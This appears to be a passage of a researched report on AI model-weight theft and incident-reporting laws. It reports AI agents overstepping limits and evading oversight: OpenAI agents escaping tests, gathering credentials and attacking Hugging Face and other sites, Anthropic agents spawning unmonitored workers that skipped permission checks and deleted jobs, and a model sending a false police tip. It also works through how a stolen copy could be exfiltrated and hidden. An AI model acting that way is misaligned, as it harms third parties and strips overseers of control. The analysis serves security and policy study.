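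The model's size would not necessarily have prevented agents from sending it out. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, nearly three hours later. That is long enough to send a terabyte at one gigabit per second. Agents had also had internet access since 8 July, long enough to send a terabyte at 10 megabits per second. OpenAI lists detection of unusually large transfers among the improvements it made after the incident, so the research network may not have had adequate detection in July.

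The agents' apparent lack of motive is not conclusive either. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. An agent that collects whatever might be useful could take model weights for the same reason. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which can reinforce the habit. But neither company's account describes an agent trying to copy a model, and doing so would have been unlike almost everything the other agents did.

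It therefore seems unlikely that a copy left, though the published evidence does not rule it out. OpenAI could come much closer to proving that none did with the access logs of the systems that store its weights and the total data that left its network between late May and the end of July. If no agent opened the weight files, or if the outgoing data was smaller than the model, no agent can have sent out a complete copy directly. The agents read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July, so the cloud provider's traffic records would be more convincing than OpenAI's own. An outside examiner could check the logs and the total without publishing the size of the model.

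Hugging Face's records can help answer only part of this question. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the company logged more than 17,000 events during the attack and found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. But that does not rule out someone uploading a new file to an account, and a very large upload would not look unusual on a site where developers regularly publish very large models.

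### Escapes found by searching old logs

The attack on Hugging Face prompted developers to look for others. By the end of July, OpenAI and outside experts were going through logs from earlier in the year and had already found more escapes, according to Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish how many there had been or when they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged a few cases in which agents in other tests had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services. As of 28 July, it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

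At least one more case became public later, in September, when Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents taking over a forum in Germany. OpenAI called the incident a "misalignment", the usual term for a model pursuing something its developer did not intend.

Anthropic had also been slow to notice. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three other companies, in incidents going back to April. It admitted that it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched the test logs as they came in.

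According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Until they do, the number of known escapes will depend partly on how thoroughly each company has searched its own records, and a company that reports none may have missed some.

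## Reporting laws: whether a theft would become public

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to officials. The two state laws mention stolen weights, but they require a developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The European rules are probably stricter, though they may not cover models that a company keeps to itself. None of the three requires a developer to tell the public.

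### California's SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury";
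- harm from a catastrophic risk, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

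The first clause covers access to a model's weights but not use of the model without them. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview apparently never accessed its weights, so the clause would not have applied to them even if someone had been hurt.

A theft doesn't fit the second clause, because the model itself has to do something that leads to the loss, and it does nothing when a person copies it. This is true even though the law counts intangible property and a frontier model could well be worth more than $1 billion. The law doesn't count a fall in the value of the developer's shares as a loss.

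A model that copied itself would be evading its developer's control, and if it hid the copying from the developer's monitoring, the fourth clause could apply as well. A developer might therefore have to report a copy made by a model but not an identical copy made by an engineer.

California has already had to apply these definitions to OpenAI's escaped agents. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had considered it arguable whether the fourth clause applied, because the agents had perhaps deceived OpenAI, but it was harder to say that they had demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an engineer quietly copied a checkpoint, the state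 would have even weaker grounds for treating the theft as a reportable incident, since no model would have deceived anybody.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to file a report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline does not help with a quiet theft, because it applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report.

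These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

SB 53 could also bring a theft to light by barring large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company may keep quiet about a theft, but it could break the law by assuring the public that its weights were safe when it knew they were not. A direct denial is therefore somewhat better evidence than silence that no theft occurred, although a company that has failed to notice a theft can deny it in good faith.

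The law also protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents. For this purpose it defines such incidents more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". These employees may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Those reports are confidential too, and SB 53 offers no similar protection for talking to a newspaper, which is how the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became known. The law does not protect contractors, and the person who told Bloomberg about Mythos worked for one. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to the bill.

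SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries cover the risks of using a model, so they need not mention a theft.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with text that closely follows California's law, including its four kinds of incident and its requirement of death or bodily injury.

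The version that the New York State Senate first passed was more demanding. Under it, an incident of a listed kind counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A theft of weights would meet that test much more easily, because the risk rises as soon as a stranger has the file. Under the amended law, the developer doesn't have to report a theft until it has injured someone.

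New York sets a stricter reporting deadline than California. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred, or after it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. A company with strong evidence therefore can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

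New York's RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, including those used only internally. Reports are exempt from public disclosure, and yearly anonymised summaries start in January 2028. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version has no whistleblower protections or compulsory outside audits. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which defines critical safety incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

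### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the models and the infrastructure that runs them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that these duties begin when a company places a model on the European market. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was never on sale, so the duties may not have covered it.

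This is an awkward gap, because unreleased models are the ones a rival would most want to steal.

For models on the market, the Act's code of practice appears to cover even a theft that has hurt nobody. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show how they comply with the Act. It classes the exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach, and signatories are expected to file a first report about five days after they become aware of it. A company that has not signed would have to report it only if a theft that has hurt nobody counts as a "serious incident" under the Act itself.

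The report would go to officials. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows the European authorities to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The US government could therefore learn from them about a theft that an American company had no duty to report at home, while the public might still not be told.

### A quiet theft discovered after six months

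Suppose somebody copies the weights of an American company's best model on 15 December 2026. The company operates in California and New York. It discovers the copying on 15 June 2027, 182 days later, and nobody has been hurt.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company report the theft? | No | No | Probably, if it sells the model in the EU and has signed the code |
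| Who receives reports? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| When would a report be due, if one were required? | 30 June | 18 June | About 20 June |
| Are models used only internally covered? | Yes | Yes | Possibly not |
| What would the public get? | At most, part of an anonymised yearly summary | At most, part of an anonymised yearly summary | No automatic announcement |

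The earliest and latest reporting deadlines are only 12 days apart, while the theft goes unnoticed for 182 days. Each deadline starts when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. The deadlines can therefore shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but they do little to speed up discovery, and a company that seldom checks its logs has less to report because it discovers less.

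In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but no reporting deadline would have been running for nearly all of that time, because Anthropic had not yet noticed the incident.

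The theft could still become reportable later. If the thief used the model in September 2027 to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, both states would require a report because the theft would have resulted in a death. But the company might never connect the attack with its model, and investigators at the hospital would have no reason to ask about a theft they had not heard of.

Even then, the public might learn only that the number of incidents in a yearly summary had gone up by one. The first summaries to include the theft would be due in January 2028, more than a year after it happened. The company could also voluntarily go to the FBI, as Google did about Linwei Ding. If prosecutors then brought charges, the case would probably become public much as his did.

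### Confidential reports and public ones

California's legislature justified secrecy by arguing that publishing a report could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a serious argument in cases of weight theft. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing, and an early announcement might have given him time to leave or destroy the files. Publicity may also attract more thieves if the developer hasn't yet fixed the flaw that the first one used.

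Confidentiality can also make reports more honest. Hoefer observes that a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects its report to be used in court has a reason to include as little as the law allows. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them.

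Anonymised reports make it difficult for outsiders to count incidents. If California lists three for a year and New York lists two, the total could be between three and five, because a company may have reported the same incident to both states. Nobody outside government could match an entry to a known event or check whether an incident was missing. Arnold and Llerena also credit outside experts with much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Those experts could analyse the attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public.

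In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties whose websites or services its models had interfered with. It published anonymised summaries of what the models had done, but said it would give each organisation the facts and "defer to them on if and when to make the incident public". The policy is understandable where publicity would harm the victim, for instance by drawing attention to a weakness in its website.

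According to the newsletter thezvi, Mackenzie Arnold, one of the two authors who examined the state laws, objects that other incident-reporting systems, including those for cybersecurity, work differently. They allow a delay of at most 90 days and almost never leave the decision to the victim, partly because the company responsible could pressure or pay the victim to stay silent.

OpenAI's policy would offer even less assurance if it were applied to stolen weights. The developer would be the victim, so letting the victim decide whether to disclose the theft would leave the decision with the company that has most to lose from publicity. People whom the thief might later attack with the model would have no say, because nobody can identify them in advance.

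Most arguments for confidentiality support delaying disclosure or leaving out technical details, rather than permanent secrecy. An announcement some months later that a complete copy of a named model had left its developer's control would give little help to another thief, but it would let outsiders count the theft and look out for the model.

### Federal proposals by December 2026

The federal government has asked developers to report incidents, but Congress has not required them to. The accord technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked an official at the Department of War to design a reporting process. It is unclear what would happen to a company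 that ignored the demand.

Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the day after the Super Intelligence Force's first formal meeting. Hoefer explains that the guidance separates control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also invite reports of near misses. A model that copied itself without instructions would fit the first category. Theft by a person belongs in the second, but the force's demand also covers breaches and hacks.

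The AI Incident Reporting Act would deal with a theft more directly than any other bill before Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious cases. In the example above, the company's report would be due on 22 June 2027 if the department had set its thresholds low enough to include a theft that injured no one. There is no sign that the bill has advanced since it was introduced.

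Other AI bills got further. By 17 September, 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the 11 would require incident reporting and outside audits.

In early December the main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the new MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would oversee the testing of advanced models and could block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Testing a model does not show whether somebody has copied it, but a theft might be harder to hide from government evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. Most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

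Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warns that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. The states' definitions already exclude a quiet theft, so the override would weaken reporting of weight theft only if the federal definition of a major incident were even narrower.

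Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The states may act sooner. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). California could make a quiet theft reportable just by removing the condition about death or bodily injury from the law's clause on model weights.

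## What the absence of a reported theft shows

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues had known of no confirmed case a year earlier. LLaMA and Miqu did leak, but both are now far behind the frontier. Perhaps no thief has succeeded, or perhaps one has and outsiders haven't found out. The more likely outsiders would be to hear of a theft, the more strongly the lack of reports suggests that none has happened.

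### The closest candidates

Anthropic said little in April about the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview, but it gave more detail in its August risk report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, explains that contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that nobody accessed any model weights. It closed the route on the day it learned of the problem, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted the company.

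That direct denial covers only one incident. OpenAI has given no such assurance about the agents that took over one of its research clusters in July, though probably no copy of the model got out.

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were poorly protected against hackers working for China and other states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the claim rests on security assessments described by two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. The experts quoted said the companies were vulnerable but did not say that a state had already taken a model.

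The security officer David Lindner came closest to claiming a theft when he said in April that China must already have access to Mythos. But he was inferring this from the weakness of the restrictions, and he was talking about access to the model rather than possession of its weights. Officials with classified information may know more than they can say, but outsiders can't treat that possibility as evidence of a theft, because it would exist whether or not one had taken place.

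### Which attackers the defences should stop

The assessments used a scale from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Approximate effort behind such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
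| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest of those powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, also places the frontier companies at roughly level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they had not fully reached level 3, which she called "well below what you need" against a state like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

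The budgets in the table are small compared with the value of the target. ProtoThema puts the cost of training the most powerful models at billions of dollars. An attack that level 4 should stop would cost at most 1% of a $1 billion training run.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That's a fair complaint about the exact rating, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences. It matters less for the main point, which Anthropic concedes in its own documents.

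According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic's security standard still does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, state actors that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Leaving out insiders is awkward because they belong to level 3 on RAND's scale, though it fits quite well with the reported rating of "at or slightly below" that level. The August report adds that no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers.

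Anthropic lists controls that would make it harder for a state to steal model weights. Employees' devices run only pre-approved software. Anyone with privileged access to its cloud systems has to log in again every hour, and a stolen password should be useless from a computer outside approved networks. Technical rules also prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. In the August version, however, Anthropic attached caveats to six of its ten main controls and removed those caveats from the public text without saying which six controls they applied to, according to ai.rud.is.

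A rating near level 3 therefore makes it plausible that a capable state would succeed if it tried hard enough. It does not show that any state has tried, and several might have tried and failed. Rosen proposes, among other improvements, isolating systems from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Both would slow research, which gives companies racing each other a reason to put them off, so the weakness may last for some time.

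### How long a break-in can go unnoticed

Companies in general now find intruders fairly quickly. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time between break-in and discovery was 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024. But that figure includes ransomware attacks, in which the intruders reveal themselves to demand payment.

Spies are harder to find. In September 2025 Google's investigators described a hacking campaign, probably linked to China, against American technology companies, law firms and others. The intruders had stayed for an average of 393 days. That was often longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators could not tell how the intruders had got in. The average also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

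Limits on outgoing traffic also protect less against a patient intruder. Sending out five terabytes of weights over 393 days would take an average of about 1.2 megabits per second, less than many video streams use.

The incidents in Anthropic's August report, though not thefts, show how long a fault can persist at a company that takes monitoring seriously. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with it. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse, but for eleven months nothing had alerted it to the missing filters.

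In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of the agents was monitored. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many other jobs. A thief who copies a file deletes nothing, so the victim gets no comparable signal.

Developers probably guard the weights better than they watch the rest of their networks, and none of these incidents involved a safeguard equivalent to two-person approval. The chance of detecting a theft of weights could therefore be much higher than the incidents suggest. No developer has published the result of a test in which a hired team tried to steal its weights, so outsiders have no direct measurement of that chance.

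### How small a hidden copy is

A thief who wants to use a finished frontier model privately needs only enough memory to hold it. Training the model takes thousands of chips, and serving it to millions of customers takes many more.

Suppose a stolen model has 1.05 trillion parameters, about as many as the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. At one byte for each parameter, the weights take up

1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

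A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

The model therefore just fits on one server, with 78 gigabytes of memory left over. The server needs that memory to store a working record of each conversation, which grows with the length of the text, so it could handle only a few long tasks at a time. Adding a second server raises the spare memory to 1,206 gigabytes, enough for a sizeable team.

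Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so its models may need more. A five-terabyte model would fit on five such servers, with 640 gigabytes to spare. At full load they would draw about 50 kilowatts, roughly what 40 American homes use on average. Satellite pictures can reveal a large training centre under construction, but they can't pick out five extra machines in a building that holds hundreds. Storing the model without running it would take only a single hard drive.

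This arithmetic weakens the argument that a stolen model would be hard to hide because frontier AI needs enormous data centres. But the hardware a thief needs grows with the amount of work the model does. Running 10,000 agents day and night, or training the model much further, would take a far larger cluster and be easier to notice.

### Who would give themselves away

Outsiders can investigate a suspected copy only if they can get its weights or its answers, and they can get neither if the thief never sells access or publishes anything.

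| Possible thief | Main reason to take the weights | How the public might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who thinks the model should be free | To publish it | The file appears online |
| A criminal gang | To demand a ransom or sell the file | A threat to the developer, or an offer to buyers |
| A rival company | To catch up | A suspiciously similar product, or a former employee |
| An intelligence agency | To use the model in secret | A defector, or another country's spies |

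No stolen frontier model has surfaced. This is good evidence against a theft by anyone in the first row of the table, and some evidence against a theft by anyone in the second or third. It is weaker for those two because a gang might get a ransom and keep its promise of silence, and a rival could pass off a stolen model's abilities as the result of its own research or of distillation. It is almost no evidence against a theft by anyone in the fourth row.

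Current defences also affect which thieves are likely to succeed. A developer at level 3 should stop most activists and criminals, who tend to make their thefts known. States are the most likely to get through, and they have the best reasons to keep a theft secret. Most successful thefts may therefore stay secret, even if most attempts would come from thieves who would publicise them.

An agency that used a stolen model to break into computers would leave some traces on them. Investigators might notice that the attacks were unusually fast or relied on many previously unknown flaws. But attacks by human experts, or by someone using an open-weight model or a legitimate account with a frontier model, can leave much the same traces. Investigators would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that somebody had stolen a frontier model.

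### Would a spy want the weights?

A company can get a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 are modest evidence that the Chinese companies accused of them did not have Claude's weights. A company that had them would have little need for millions of exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax would not have had to switch its requests to Anthropic's new model within a day of its release. But an intelligence agency could have the weights without sharing them with companies, since every additional user makes exposure more likely.

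Spies may also prefer stealing a developer's methods to stealing a model. A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, and Bengio and colleagues' estimate suggests that openly available models would overtake it in less than a year. A description of how to train better models could improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Such a description is also much smaller than a model, so limits on outgoing data hardly protect it.

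Recent discoveries in cryptography may have made such documents more tempting. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by AI companies threatened existing encryption. ProtoThema explains that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Such a service might want a few pages of mathematics more than terabytes of weights. Storing messages in this way also shows that spies are prepared to keep something valuable for years without revealing that they have it.

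Training methods are useful only to somebody with the chips and staff to apply them, but a state that can't afford to train a frontier model could still run a stolen one on a few servers. An intruder who can reach the weights can probably also take many of the documents describing those methods.

Stealing the weights also gives a spy privacy, because outsiders can't read the requests sent to a stolen copy. A spy who instead asks Claude for help through an ordinary account gives an American company a record of what the spy is working on. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests.

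The thief would also escape the filters. According to ai.rud.is, the public model Fable 5 has exactly the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 and differs in having classifiers that block more requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow because it is making the alternatives to theft harder. It now checks customers more strictly and tries to make Fable 5's answers less useful for distillation. A smaller model shortens and rewords the comments that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task, because a rival could train a model on the originals. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the protected answers improved less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust", so distillation probably remains an option for now.

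The argument from spies' preferences is reasonable for companies that want to build their own products, but weaker for an agency that wants to use a model secretly and without restrictions.

### How much the silence changes the odds

A simple probability calculation shows how much the lack of a reported theft should change our estimate that one has happened. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that somebody has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. Let q be the probability that such a theft would be public by now. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured p or q.

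Imagine 1,000 possible histories of the past few years, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5. A theft happens in 300 of them, and the public knows about it in 150 of those. Since the public knows of no theft, we can rule out those 150, which leaves 850. A theft has happened in 150 of the 850, so the probability of a theft is 150/850, or about 0.18.

In general, the probability of a theft given the silence is

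p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and stayed hidden. The denominator is the total chance of no reported theft, whether or not one happened. The formula assumes no false reports and at most one theft.

| Probability before considering the silence | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| p = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| p = 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

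The absence of a reported theft is strong evidence that none has happened if a theft would almost certainly become public. But if the probability of that, q, is only 0.1, the absence barely changes anyone's estimate of p, the probability that a theft has happened, and people who disagreed about p before will still disagree.

There are two ways for a theft to become public. Either the developer notices it and the news gets out, or outsiders discover it by themselves. If d is the chance that the developer notices, s the chance that the news then becomes public, and o the chance that outsiders would otherwise discover the theft, then

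q = ds + (1 − ds)o

For a quiet theft by a state, one might guess d = 0.3, o = 0.05 and s = 0.3, since the American laws don't require a developer to report a theft that has hurt nobody. These values give q of about 0.14. For a thief who means to publish or sell the weights, guesses of d = 0.5, s = 0.5 and o = 0.8 give q = 0.85.

Estimating these two kinds of theft separately is better than averaging them. If the initial 0.3 consists of 0.2 for a quiet theft and 0.1 for a noisy one, then when no theft is reported, the probability of a noisy theft falls to about 0.02, while that of a quiet theft falls only to 0.19. The total is now 0.21, and quiet theft accounts for more than nine tenths of it.

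A recent theft has also had little time to become public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months before December 2026, and Google did not notice what Linwei Ding had taken until 19 months after his first upload. Suppose that every theft eventually becomes public, with a 5% chance of doing so in each month that it is still secret. If a thief took Mythos Preview's weights at a random moment in those eight months, the chance that the public would know by now is about 18%. So q may be low for current models even if few thefts stay secret for ever.

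The choice of p is harder to defend than any of these steps. A value of 0.3 follows if five developers each had an independent 7% chance of having lost a current model's weights. Someone could reasonably choose a higher figure if they think that states are trying hard to steal weights and that level 3 means what RAND intended. They could choose a lower one if they think that spies mostly want methods, or that limits on access and outgoing traffic work better than outsiders realise.

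A deliberate search would be far more informative than the absence of a reported theft. Suppose independent examiners searched every frontier developer's access logs and traffic records, and could expect to uncover four out of five thefts. If they found none, a 0.28 probability that a theft had occurred would drop to about 0.07. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. He wants them to assess what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, but similar access would let them look for a theft.
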